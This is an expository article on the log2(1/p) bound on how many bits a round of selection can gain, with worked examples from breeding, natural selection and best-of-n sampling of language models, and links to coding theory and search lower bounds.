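# How many bits a round of selection can gain: the log2(1/p) bound in breeding, evolution and best-of-n sampling

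## Selection as a filter, and how its effect is counted in bits

Selection keeps some of a set of candidates and discards the rest. Dairy farmers select when they breed only from the cows that give the most milk. In natural selection, some organisms leave offspring and others do not, without anyone choosing. Engineers who work with language models, the programs behind chatbots, select when they have a model write several answers to one question and keep the best. According to information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, a round of selection that keeps a fraction p of the candidates can shift their distribution by at most log2(1/p) bits. This limit is easy to misapply because biologists and computer scientists use "bits" for several different quantities.

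Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), an essay for general readers, uses the example of a pair of animals with sixteen offspring. In a population of stable size, all but two of the sixteen must die or fail to reproduce. Yudkowsky counts this as 3 bits of selection pressure, because two of sixteen is one in eight, or three halvings. The same arithmetic applies when a language model writes sixteen answers to one question and a scoring program ranks them and keeps the best two.

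Each offspring and each answer is a candidate. The base distribution is the distribution of candidates before selection. For animals, it is how common each genotype (complete set of gene variants) is, and for a model, it is how probable each possible output is for a given prompt. The sixteen candidates are a sample from this distribution. If a model answers a question correctly one time in four, correct answers have a probability of 1/4 in the base distribution, even if a batch of sixteen contains seven correct answers or none. The selected fraction, p, is the share of candidates that selection keeps, which is 1/8 in both examples.

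The scoring program uses truncation selection, which means it ranks candidates by score and keeps exactly those above a cutoff. Breeders do the same with milk yield. Selection in nature is rarely so exact. For example, a slow rabbit sometimes escapes the fox that catches a fast one. If a flood drowns fourteen of the sixteen offspring regardless of their genes, the selected fraction is still 1/8, but the two survivors are a random sample, so the distribution they are drawn from has not changed. The selected fraction therefore sets an upper limit on the effect of selection, and the actual effect can be anywhere from zero to that limit.

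### Bits as halvings

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon's 1948 paper that founded information theory, introduced the bit as a unit and credits the word to J. W. Tukey. Shannon measured a number of possibilities by its logarithm, which is in bits when the base is 2. A relay, a switch with two positions, stores one bit. Each additional relay doubles the number of possible states and so adds one bit. A teleprinter with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol, because 32 is 2⁵.

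A bit is one halving of the possibilities. Finding out which of 32 symbols a sender has in mind takes five yes-or-no questions, if each question rules out half of the remaining symbols. The number of bits need not be whole. A decimal digit picks out one of ten possibilities, so it carries log2(10), or about 3.32 bits.

Logarithms suit selection because they turn multiplication into addition. Suppose a breeder rejects half of a litter for poor health and then three quarters of the remainder for poor temperament. The breeder keeps 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the litter, which is 1 + 2 = 3 bits of selection. Applying both standards at once would also keep one in eight and give the same 3 bits.

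Papers on language models usually take logarithms to the base e, about 2.718, which gives a result in nats, the units Shannon called natural units. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 3 bits of the breeder's filter would appear in such a paper as about 2.08 nats.

### KL divergence: how far a distribution has moved

Counting halvings measures how severe a filter is. To measure what the filter did to the candidates, one has to compare the distribution after selection with the distribution before it. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the average, over draws from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much likelier each draw is under the new distribution than under the old one. As a formula, with the sum running over every possible candidate x,

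D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(x) · log2[ new(x) / old(x) ].

The measure depends on ratios because it uses a logarithm. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, calls the logarithmic scale the natural one for relative magnitudes. A gene variant that rises from 1% to 2% of a population has doubled, and so has one that rises from 40% to 80%, so each enters the average as one bit.

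For example, if a model answers a question correctly with probability 1/4, selection might raise the share of correct answers to 3/4 among the survivors.

- Correct answers have become three times as likely, and log2(3) = 1.585.
- Wrong answers have become a third as likely, and log2(1/3) = −1.585.
- A draw from the survivors is correct three times in four, so the average is 0.75 × 1.585 − 0.25 × 1.585 = 0.79 bits.

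A perfect filter would keep every correct answer and discard every wrong one. The share of correct answers would rise from a quarter to 100%, so the divergence would be log2(4) = 2 bits. Since the filter would keep a quarter of all answers, p would be 1/4 and the divergence would equal the log2(1/p) ceiling.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It doesn't show whether selection made things better or worse. If a model is right half the time, the divergence is 0.19 bits whether selection raises its accuracy to 3/4 or lowers it to 1/4.

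The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence of the all-correct survivors from the original answers is 2 bits, but the divergence of the original answers from the survivors is infinite, because the original answers include wrong ones, which have zero probability among the survivors. Frank measures the information that natural selection accumulates by adding the divergences in both directions, a sum known as the Jeffreys divergence. This sum is infinite whenever a filter removes every candidate of some type, so log2(1/p) cannot be a limit on it. The limit applies only to the divergence of the survivors from the base distribution. That divergence stays finite because selection only removes candidates, so every type among the survivors already had some probability beforehand.

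Population geneticists and machine-learning researchers use KL divergence for nearly opposite purposes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use it to measure what selection has achieved, by comparing the genotypes that evolve under selection with those that would have evolved without it. If selection determines the letter at n positions in a DNA sequence, each with four possible letters, the divergence is 2n bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, want an adjusted model to diverge as little as possible from the original for a given improvement, because a model that has changed only slightly keeps most of its original abilities.

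### Mutual information

KL divergence compares two distributions of the same variable, while mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one variable changes the distribution of another. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, give the example of cacti and climate. Finding a cactus is evidence that the local climate is dry, and a dry climate raises the chance of finding cacti.

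Suppose half of all sites are dry and half are wet, and that drought-resistant plants make up 3/4 of the plants at dry sites and 1/4 at wet ones, so their share across all sites is 1/2. Someone who learns that a site is dry should raise the probability that a plant there is drought-resistant from 1/2 to 3/4, and someone who learns that it is wet should lower it to 1/4. The KL divergence is 0.19 bits in each case, so the average, which is the mutual information, is also 0.19 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so checking whether one plant is drought-resistant provides, on average, 0.19 bits about whether its site is dry or wet.

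Biologists still disagree about which quantity to call the information created by selection. A common method counts two bits for each position in a genome where a change would harm the organism. Peck and Waxman test this method on the NK model, a mathematical model of evolution in which the effect of one DNA position on fitness can depend on the letters at other positions. When every position depends on every other, a randomly chosen genome of 5,000,000 positions acquires only about 17 beneficial mutations before any further single change would make it less fit. A change at any position would then be harmful, so the method gives a total of 10,000,000 bits. But selection has altered only about one position in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start. A list of the 17 changes would take roughly 400 bits.

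Peck and Waxman propose measuring how much taking natural selection into account reduces uncertainty about an organism's type. They start from the expected reproductive success of every possible type in a given place. Their measure differs from the KL divergence between survivors and candidates in a single round, so a limit on one is not automatically a limit on the other.

### The data processing inequality

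Processing cannot increase KL divergence or mutual information, a result known as the data processing inequality. Copying, summarising, sorting and adding noise all count as processing, provided that the procedure treats candidates from both distributions alike and takes no further information from the source.

The perfect filter raised the share of correct answers from 1/4 to 1, a shift of 2 bits. Suppose a clerk marks every answer "right" or "wrong" and makes a mistake one time in ten. Among the survivors, 90% of the marks read "right". Among the original answers, 30% do, with 22.5% coming from correct answers marked properly and 7.5% from wrong answers marked "right" by mistake. The KL divergence between the two sets of marks is 1.15 bits. The clerk's errors lose the other 0.85 bits, and no later processing of the marks alone can recover them.

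The same holds for mutual information. A traveller cannot learn more about the climate from a blurred photograph of a plant than from the plant itself, so the photograph can provide at most 0.19 bits.

In biology the processing is often the development of an organism from its genes. Hledík and colleagues show that selection can never shift organisms' traits more than it shifts their genotypes. It can shift traits less, because different genotypes sometimes lead to the same trait, and because chance and environment weaken the link between the two. This is one reason a breeder who selects strictly on a visible trait may change the genes much less than the selected fraction suggests.

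### The bound

Keeping a fraction p of the candidates can shift a survivor's distribution by at most log2(1/p) bits. This shift, called "bits of shift" below, is the KL divergence of one survivor's distribution from the base distribution. The limit holds because selection can make any type of candidate at most 1/p times as common among the survivors as it was before. For example, a filter that keeps one candidate in eight can make a type at most eight times as common, which gives a limit of 3 bits.

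| Selected fraction p | Largest possible shift, log2(1/p) |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 bit |
| 1/10 | 3.32 bits |
| 1/100 | 6.64 bits |
| 1/1000 | 9.97 bits |

Raising the ceiling by one bit requires twice as many candidates per survivor. Moving from one in ten to one in a hundred takes ten times as many candidates and raises the ceiling by 3.32 bits. Moving to one in a thousand takes ten times as many again and adds another 3.32 bits. A breeder or programmer who examined a million candidates for every one kept would still have a ceiling just under 20 bits.

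The claim arose in population genetics around 1960. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance, and tied the rate at which it accumulates to the loss of fitness that selection entails. Yudkowsky traces the argument about sixteen offspring to Kimura's work. His essay also derived a maximum of 25 megabytes for the meaningful part of the human genome, which he withdrew after his own simulation failed to reproduce it. That calculation relied on additional assumptions about mutation, so its failure is not evidence against the limit on a single round of selection.

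In work on language models, the counterpart is the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from a model, scores them and returns the highest scorer. One output in n survives, so the divergence is at most log2(n) bits, or 4 bits for sixteen outputs. Researchers had long used a slightly smaller figure, log(n) − (n−1)/n in nats, as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derived the same limit using the data processing inequality.

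## Why keeping a fraction p gains at most log2(1/p) bits

The proof compares how common each type of candidate is before and after selection. A type is a complete description of a candidate, such as one genotype or one exact output. As in the definition of KL divergence, old(x) is the probability of type x in the base distribution, and new(x) is its probability among the survivors.

### A clean cutoff

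Suppose selection keeps every candidate of certain types and discards all the others. Truncation selection does this when it applies a fixed cutoff to a score that depends only on the type. The types above the cutoff have a combined probability of p in the base distribution. Among the survivors their probabilities must add up to 1, and selection has not changed their proportions to one another. Each probability therefore rises by the same factor:

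new(x) = old(x) / p.

KL divergence is the survivors' average of log2[new(x)/old(x)]. The ratio is 1/p for every survivor, so the average is exactly log2(1/p).

For example, a model might give answer A with probability 50%, B with 30%, C with 15% and D with 5%. A filter that keeps only C and D keeps 20% of the outputs. Of those, 75% are C and 25% are D. Both are five times as common as before, so the shift is log2(5), or 2.32 bits.

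The number of types that pass the filter doesn't matter. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), a survey of measures of divergence, gives this result in nats as its first example.

A clean filter is also the smallest change that makes success certain. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on why some training methods make language models forget less than others, proves this with an identity. For any distribution that contains only types above the cutoff, the divergence from the base distribution equals log2(1/p) plus the divergence from the clean filter's survivors. For example, a model that always answered C would be 2.74 bits from the base distribution above. The clean filter accounts for 2.32 bits, and dropping D adds the other 0.42.

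### Filters that make mistakes

Most selection is less exact. Let a(x) be the probability that selection keeps a candidate of type x. The selected fraction p is then the average of a(x) over the base distribution, and the survivors' distribution is

new(x) = old(x) · a(x) / p.

A type becomes more common if its chance of surviving is above average and less common if it is below. The logarithm of the ratio new(x)/old(x) is log2(1/p) + log2 a(x). Averaging over the survivors gives

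D(new ‖ old) = log2(1/p) + Σ new(x) · log2 a(x).

Since a(x) is a probability, it is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. The second term therefore cannot raise the total, and the gain is at most log2(1/p) bits.

A filter reaches the bound when the second term of the formula is zero, which requires a(x) = 1 for every type among the survivors. Selection must therefore keep all candidates of a type or none, as a clean cutoff does.

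Suppose 10% of candidates are good, and a filter keeps a good candidate with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Good candidates that pass make up 9% of the original set, and so do bad ones that pass, because there are nine times as many bad candidates. The filter therefore keeps a fraction 0.18, and the ceiling is log2(1/0.18) = 2.47 bits. Good candidates have risen from 10% to 50% of the set, and bad ones have fallen from 90% to 50%. The gain is 0.5 × log2(5) + 0.5 × log2(5/9) = 0.74 bits, less than a third of the ceiling.

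Nearly all of the missing 1.74 bits come from bad candidates that got through. Each bad survivor had only a 10% chance of passing and so contributes log2(0.1), or −3.32 bits, to the second term. Each good survivor contributes only −0.15. When good candidates are rare, a filter gains much more from rejecting bad candidates reliably than from never losing a good one:

| Chance of keeping a good candidate | Chance of keeping a bad one | Selected fraction p | Ceiling | Actual shift |
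|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.47 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 2.40 bits | 0.82 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 3.34 bits | 2.59 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

A filter can also fall short of the ceiling without letting any bad candidate through. If half of a model's answers are correct, and a program keeps one answer in sixteen, with every kept answer correct, the ceiling is 4 bits. The shift is only 1 bit, the same as if the program had kept every correct answer. The other 3 bits are lost because the program discarded seven of every eight correct answers at random.

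Whether a cutoff is clean can depend on what counts as a type. A strict cutoff on milk yield is clean for yields but not for genotypes, because feed and luck can put two cows with the same genotype on opposite sides of the cutoff.

### The limit on any single outcome

Because a(x) is at most 1, new(x) is at most old(x)/p. So selection that keeps a fraction p can make a type at most 1/p times as common as it was. Adding up types gives the same limit for any group of them, such as all correct answers or all animals with a certain gene variant.

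Selection can therefore make an outcome with a base probability of 1/1000 certain only if it keeps at most one candidate in 1000, which is at least 9.97 bits of filtering. To give the outcome an even chance, selection must keep at most one candidate in 500, which is at least 8.97 bits. Keeping one candidate in eight can raise the probability to at most 0.8%, however good the scoring is.

This limit on ratios is stricter than the limit on KL divergence. A KL divergence limit of 3 bits would allow an outcome's probability to rise from 0.1% to almost 40%, because KL divergence is an average over all draws, and the other 60% would be of types that had become less common. A filter that keeps one candidate in eight cannot produce this distribution, because it can make an outcome at most eight times as likely, and this rise is about 400-fold.

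The cap on ratios is the only restriction on what a filter can do. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) describes rejection sampling, a method John von Neumann published in 1951 for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. Each type has a ratio between its new probability and its old one, and M is the largest of these ratios. The method keeps each draw with probability equal to its type's ratio divided by M. The survivors follow the new distribution exactly, and on average one draw in M survives. In the example with the rare outcome, the method would keep every candidate with that outcome and about one in 670 of the rest, or one in 400 overall. Keeping one in 400 allows a gain of up to log2(400) = 8.64 bits, but the shift in this example is only about 3 bits.

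A small shift can thus require a severe filter, and some shifts can't be produced by any filter. If a trait follows a bell curve, moving the whole curve up by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of only 0.72 bits. But the factor by which the move raises a value's probability grows without limit as the value gets further above the mean, so no filter that keeps a fixed fraction of candidates can reproduce the moved curve exactly. Block and Polyanskiy therefore ask how many draws it takes to get every event's probability within a small amount ε of its target. If one knows only that the divergence is D nats, the number of draws can grow roughly as e^(D/ε).

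The cap also applies to bad outcomes. If one output in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, at most one in 1,250 of the survivors of a one-in-eight filter will contain it, even if the scoring program gives the error a high score. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a design for AI systems with this guarantee, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Her "quantilizer" picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution of actions, instead of taking the highest-scoring action. The design is meant for cases where the score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's example is a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

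### Choosing from a finite batch

So far p has been a share of the base distribution, but breeders and programmers choose from a limited number of candidates. If someone makes N independent draws, keeps k of them by any rule, and picks one of the k at random, the shift is at most log2(N/k) bits.

If a type of candidate has base probability old(x), a batch of N contains N × old(x) candidates of that type on average. The k survivors cannot include more of them than the batch did. The probability that a randomly picked survivor is of this type is the average number of such survivors divided by k, so it is at most (N/k) × old(x). Since no type becomes more than N/k times as likely, the KL divergence is at most log2(N/k).

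For k = 1, Block and Polyanskiy prove the same cap for any rule that picks one of n draws. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) applies it to language models, where choosing among N sampled responses can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the original model. The counting argument doesn't require the draws to be independent, as long as each one on its own follows the base distribution, so it also covers a litter of siblings, which share many of their genes.

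In a finite batch, truncation selection usually falls short of the limit. With two survivors out of sixteen, the ceiling is 3 bits, but the shift of a randomly picked survivor is 2.09 bits if the scores never tie. The shift is smaller because the cutoff depends on the batch. A candidate barely in the best eighth of the base distribution is sometimes eliminated because two others in its batch score higher, and a worse candidate survives in a weak batch. In larger batches with the same selected fraction, the cutoff varies less and the shift comes closer to 3 bits.

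### Successive filters

When one filter follows another, the upper limits on their shifts in bits add. Suppose the first keeps a fraction p₁ of the candidates and the second keeps a fraction p₂ of the survivors. The first multiplies any type's share by at most 1/p₁ and the second by at most 1/p₂, so together they make no type more than 1/(p₁p₂) times as common as in the base distribution. The total shift is therefore at most log2(1/p₁) + log2(1/p₂) bits. The same holds for any number of filters, so ten that each keep half of what reaches them can shift the distribution by at most 10 bits.

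The actual shifts do not add in this way. Suppose the survivors of the noisy filter, half of which are good, pass through a second filter with the same error rates. It keeps half of them, and 90% of its survivors are good. The second round's shift is 0.53 bits relative to the first round's survivors, so the two rounds' shifts add up to 1.27 bits. But the total shift from the base distribution is 2.54 bits, because the share of good candidates has risen from 10% to 90%. This is still below the combined ceiling of 3.47 bits.

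The difference comes from the averaging. The first round made good candidates five times as common, but only half of its survivors were good, so this ratio had a weight of 50% in the average. After the second round, its weight is 90%. The proof for several rounds therefore has to follow the largest ratio instead of adding up KL divergences.

The example assumes that the second filter makes its mistakes independently of the first. If a program always gives the same answer the same score, running it again with the same cutoff keeps everything that passed the first time. The second run's selected fraction is 1, so it adds zero bits.

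### What the proof takes for granted

Each step relies on the formula new(x) = old(x) · a(x)/p or on counting survivors among the original candidates. Both require that selection changes only how common the types are, not the candidates themselves. An editor who corrects wrong answers instead of discarding them violates this requirement. If one answer in a thousand was right and the editor corrects the rest, all the answers end up right. The editor has kept every answer, so p = 1 and the bound would be zero bits, yet the shift is at least 9.97 bits.

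For several rounds, the proof also requires that nothing new appears between them. Mutation can produce a genotype that no earlier survivor carried. Recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring, can do the same in sexual species. Retraining a model on its selected outputs also changes the probabilities of its next outputs. In these cases the bound still holds for each round, measured from the distribution that enters it, but the sum of these bounds no longer limits the total gain.

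For the same reason, the gain should be measured from the output that was filtered. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time and a filter keeps exactly the correct answers. If we count answers only as right or wrong, the survivors are 1 bit from the model's output. They are 9.97 bits from the output of an older model that was right one time in a thousand, but the filter contributed only 1 of those bits.

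### The same bound in population genetics

Hledík and colleagues derive a version of this limit for natural selection. In place of a(x) they use relative fitness, which in a population of constant size is proportional to a genotype's expected number of offspring. They scale it to average 1 across the population. A genotype with a relative fitness of 2 is twice as common among the parents of the next generation as in the current population. Relative fitness is therefore new(x)/old(x), where the parents are the survivors. The "cost of selection", C, is the KL divergence of the parents' distribution from the population's.

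Their limit on C uses an older quantity, the genetic load L, which measures how far the average genotype falls below the best one. If w is the highest relative fitness in the population, L = 1 − 1/w. The bound is

C ≤ log2(1/(1−L)).

C is an average of the logarithms of relative fitness, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, log2(w), which equals log2(1/(1−L)). Hledík shows in his doctoral thesis, *Genetic information and biological optimization* (2024), that truncation selection reaches this limit. If a fraction p of the population reproduces equally and the rest not at all, the load L is 1 − p and C is exactly log2(1/p).

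When even the fittest genotype sometimes fails to reproduce, the limit based on load is lower than log2(1/p), because load depends only on differences in fitness between genotypes. In the flood that drowns fourteen of sixteen offspring at random, log2(1/p) is 3 bits, but the load and the limit on C are both zero. For the noisy filter, the highest relative fitness is 5, so the load is 0.8 and the limit is 2.32 bits, while log2(1/p) is 2.47 bits.

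Load has to be measured against genotypes that exist in the population. Some earlier work instead compared the average with an ideal genotype free of harmful mutations. Hledík points out that this gives a higher load, although such an individual is very unlikely ever to exist. The bound would still hold with this higher load, but it would be looser.

Even the limit based on load is far above the actual shift when fitness differences are small. Suppose half of a population has a relative fitness of 1.01 and the other half 0.99. The load sets a limit of 0.014 bits per generation, but the actual shift is only 0.00007 bits, about 200 times less, because the gains and losses in frequency nearly cancel in the average. Hledík shows that under weak selection the shift is approximately the variance of relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2 (about 1.39), so halving the fitness differences reduces the shift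 to a quarter.

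## Bits in a survivor and bits about the selection criterion

The log2(1/p) bound limits how far selection can shift the distribution of one survivor. A complete record of which candidates were kept or rejected can hold far more information, measured in bits of choice, but that information describes the selector's criterion. When a breeder keeps 100 of 1,000 cows, each survivor's distribution shifts by at most 3.32 bits, while the list of kept and rejected cows can carry more than 460 bits about what the breeder was looking for.

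### Counting the possible choices

Keeping k of N candidates means choosing one of N!/(k!(N−k)!) possible groups, a number called "N choose k". The choice can carry at most log2 of that number in bits. For 100 cows out of 1,000, the limit is 464 bits. For a single pick from n candidates, it is log2(n) bits. With one pick, bits of choice and bits of shift have the same limit, so they are easy to confuse.

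The binary entropy h(p) gives a convenient approximation. It is the average information in one yes-or-no answer when "yes" has probability p:

h(p) = p · log2(1/p) + (1−p) · log2(1/(1−p)).

For p = 1/10, h(p) is 0.469 bits, so a thousand separate decisions carry up to N·h(p) = 469 bits. This is slightly more than the 464 bits for choosing exactly 100 candidates, because the number that pass a fixed cutoff can vary, and that number also carries a few bits.

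The list often reveals less than these upper limits. If an observer already knows that the breeder selects either for milk or for temperament, the observer can learn at most one bit about the criterion from the list, however many cows there are. If a flood determines which cows survive, the list of survivors is just as unpredictable but contains no information about any criterion.

Errors have a similar effect. The noisy filter described earlier, which kept 90% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones, passed 18% of all candidates. A list of its decisions on 1,000 candidates holds about 680 bits, but only 211 of them are information about which candidates are good, and the rest record the filter's random mistakes.

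### What the rejected candidates add

Multiplying the formula for h(p) by N splits the bits of choice between the kept and the rejected:

N·h(p) = Np · log2(1/p) + N(1−p) · log2(1/(1−p)).

With 1,000 candidates and p = 1/10, the 100 survivors account for 3.32 bits each, or 332 bits in total. The 900 rejected candidates account for 0.152 bits each, or 137 bits in total.

With a clean cutoff, the 0.152 bits also measure a shift. The rejected candidates make up nine tenths of the base distribution, so each type among them is 10/9 times as common as in the full distribution, and log2(10/9) is 0.152. The bits of choice are therefore the sum of the shifts for all the survivors and all the rejected candidates.

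| Selected fraction p | Bits of shift per survivor | Bits of choice, N = 1,000 | From the kept | From the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 1/10 | 3.32 | 469 | 332 | 137 |
| 1/100 | 6.64 | 80.8 | 66.4 | 14.4 |
| 1/1000 | 9.97 | 11.4 | 9.97 | 1.44 |

Stricter selection raises the shift of each survivor and, once p is below 1/2, lowers the bits of choice. Keeping very few candidates therefore suits a search for one exceptional candidate. To learn what the criterion is, it is better to keep about half the candidates, just as a question in twenty questions is most informative when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

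A learner that sees only the survivors misses the information the rejected candidates would give about the criterion. Because the bound on shift holds for any criterion, one survivor can provide at most 3.32 bits about the criterion, and 100 survivors at most 332. Even this assumes the learner knows the base distribution. If all 100 surviving cows are black and white, someone who never saw the rest of the herd can't tell whether the breeder prefers that pattern or every cow had it.

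Some methods of training language models use both groups. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning (training by reward), a model writes several responses to one prompt. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

### Sending a survivor as a message

Suppose someone goes through candidates one at a time and stops at the first that passes. The position of that candidate in the sequence has an entropy, or average information content, of

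h(p)/p = log2(1/p) + ((1−p)/p) · log2(1/(1−p)).

For p = 1/10 this is 4.69 bits, which is also the 469 bits of choice divided among 100 survivors. The acceptance contributes 3.32 bits. On average nine rejections come before it, and together they contribute 1.37 bits. The rejections contribute more as selection becomes stricter, but always less than log2(e), or about 1.44 bits.

Flamich and Hill (2026), in *Singular Relative Entropy Coding with Bits-Back Rejection Sampling*, explain how to use this position as a code. A sender and a receiver share the same long list of random draws from the base distribution, but only the sender knows the criterion. The sender transmits the position of the first draw that passes, and the receiver looks up that draw. The draw follows the survivors' distribution exactly, and sending its position takes about h(p)/p bits on average.

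For a clean cutoff, this code is close to the shortest possible. If the receiver knows nothing about which types the criterion favours, the message needs at least log2(1/p) bits on average, so sending the position takes at most 1.44 bits more than the minimum, apart from rounding to whole bits.

When a filter rejects many candidates at random, the position of the first one it keeps can take far more bits than the shift. In an earlier example, a model answered correctly half the time, and a program kept one answer in sixteen, all of them correct. The shift was 1 bit, but the position of the first kept answer has an entropy of 5.40 bits. *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding* (Hill, Alajaji and colleagues, 2026) removes this waste by having both parties share the random numbers that the filter uses. The receiver can then strike out the seven eighths of the list that the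 filter would reject under any criterion. Half of the remaining answers are correct, so the position in the shortened list takes only 2 bits.

Hill and colleagues proved that their code always comes within 1.44 bits of the theoretical minimum if there is a cap on how much more likely selection can make any type. Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding*, obtained the same margin without the cap by using a different sampling method. For clean filters, the bits of shift are therefore, to within 1.44 bits, the length of the shortest message that tells someone else which survivor to take.

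### One bit per generation, or one per organism

Phil Goetz, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, uses a counting argument to dispute the common claim that selection provides one bit per generation when half of a population reproduces. If someone splits a population of n organisms into two arbitrary groups and asks an infallible judge which group is fitter on average, the answer provides one bit. Goetz argues that natural selection provides more than this because it also determines which organisms belong in the fitter half.

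Goetz calculates how many bits that division provides from the number needed for a full sort. Putting n organisms in order of fitness takes about n·log2(n) bits. Dividing them into a fitter and a less fit half leaves each half unsorted, and sorting both halves would take another 2 × (n/2)·log2(n/2) bits. The division therefore provides the difference, which is n bits, or one per organism. If the organisms instead compete in pairs and the winner of each pair reproduces, the n/2 contests provide one bit each.

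The sorting formula is an approximation, and the exact value for 1,000 organisms is 995 bits. Goetz's count is otherwise correct, but it measures bits of choice. The limit of one bit per generation is also correct for bits of shift, whatever the population size. A larger population provides more evidence about what the environment favours, but it doesn't make selection on any one survivor stronger. The dispute over evolution's speed limit is partly about how much of that evidence a species can store in its genes.

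### How many comparisons a search needs

The number of bits that selection provides limits how fast a search can find the best solution to a problem. *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms* (Teytaud and Gelly, 2006) proves this for evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly generate variants of a solution and select among them. Most of these algorithms use scores only to decide which of two candidates is better.

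Each comparison has two possible results, so after c comparisons a program can have followed at most 2^c different paths. To be sure of finding the optimum, it needs at least one path for each possible location. Suppose a problem has ten adjustable quantities, and the program must find the best setting of each to one part in a thousand. There are 1000¹⁰ possible locations, or about 2^99.7, so the program needs 99.7 bits and therefore at least 100 comparisons. Allowing a 50% chance of failure lowers this minimum by only one comparison.

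With d adjustable quantities, d comparisons can therefore at best halve the error. One comparison shrinks the error to no less than 2^(−1/d) of its previous size, which is 93% for ten quantities and 99.3% for a hundred. Teytaud and Gelly call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the error falls in proportion to the number of comparisons. They also describe a simple program that converges linearly on an easy problem. It goes through the binary digits of each quantity, changes one at a time and keeps the change if the score improves.

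Comparing candidates usually takes little effort, and scoring them often takes the most. When a program uses only which candidates it kept, each scored candidate provides at most h(p) bits, which is never more than one. Convergence is therefore just as slow when measured by the number of candidates scored. Scoring many candidates in parallel and keeping the single best helps only a little, because each doubling of the batch adds one bit per round.

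A program can extract more information from the same scores by using the full ranking. Li and Tan (2018), in *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, calculate how much of the available information various search methods use. A basic evolution strategy that keeps 100 of 1,000 candidates uses the 464 bits that identify the kept group. CMA-ES, a more elaborate method, also uses the order of the kept candidates, for a total of 989 bits by Li and Tan's formula. The order of all 1,000 would contain about 8,500 bits.

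Teytaud and Gelly show that a ranking can speed up the search. On problems built for the purpose, with d adjustable quantities, their program scores the d + 1 corners of a region and uses the order of the scores to find which of (d + 1)! equal pieces contains the optimum. When d is nine, ten scores narrow the region by a factor of 3.6 million, or about 2.2 bits per score. On a still more artificial problem, the number of bits per score grows without limit.

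The limit on comparisons does not apply to programs that use numerical scores or their gradients, since a real number can carry more than one bit. For programs that use only comparisons, the limit is a minimum requirement, but Li and Tan point out that one could easily design a method that uses as much information as CMA-ES and still doesn't work.

### Why bits do not measure improvement

Neither bits of shift nor bits of choice depend on how much better the survivors are than the rest. Suppose one of a thousand answers scores 100 and the others score zero. Keeping the best answer raises the average score from 0.1 to 100. If all thousand answers score between 99 and 100, keeping the best one raises the average by less than a point. The selected fraction is 1/1000 in both cases, so the ceilings on shift and on choice are both 9.97 bits.

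Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained language models using a virtual coin toss to decide the reward for each response, regardless of whether it was correct. Some models improved anyway. One version of the open model OLMo-2 answered 13.5% of arithmetic problems correctly before training. After training, eight separate runs averaged about 40%, and four of them reached between 59% and 77.5%.

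The coin tosses contained no information about which answers were correct. But a researcher who tests all eight runs and picks the best one does use that information, so Mao and colleagues proved a limit on how much of it the choice can add. Once the candidates are fixed, the only new information is the number of the chosen candidate, and a number from 1 to N carries at most log2(N) bits. Picking one of eight runs therefore adds at most three bits about which answers are correct. The limit does not cover information that researchers use in designing the training or reveal by publishing every run's full score.

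Picking one of eight runs takes three bits, and here the best run reached 77.5% against an average of 40%. Mao and colleagues warn that their limit does not restrict improvement, because one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. Choosing between two equally good candidates also takes one bit but improves nothing. At a much earlier stage of OLMo-2's training, random rewards raised accuracy by only half a percentage point on average, so picking among eight runs could gain little.

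A count of bits is not enough to predict improvement, which also depends on how much the candidates' scores vary and how reliably selection identifies the high ones.

### Rarity measures

Two other quantities measured in bits describe how unusual a result is, regardless of how it arose. One is functional information, which the biochemist Jack Szostak proposed in 2003 and developed with the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues in 2007. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all possible sequences that perform a function at or above a given level. For example, there are 1,048,576 possible RNA molecules ten letters long. If 1,024 of them bind a certain target at least as strongly as the molecule of interest, the fraction is one in 1,024, and the molecule has 10 bits of functional information. Flamich and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the theoretical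 minimum in their coding problem.

Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) applies the same formula to anything that steers events towards preferred outcomes. It defines optimization power as the negative logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later essay, gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the optimization power is 2 bits.

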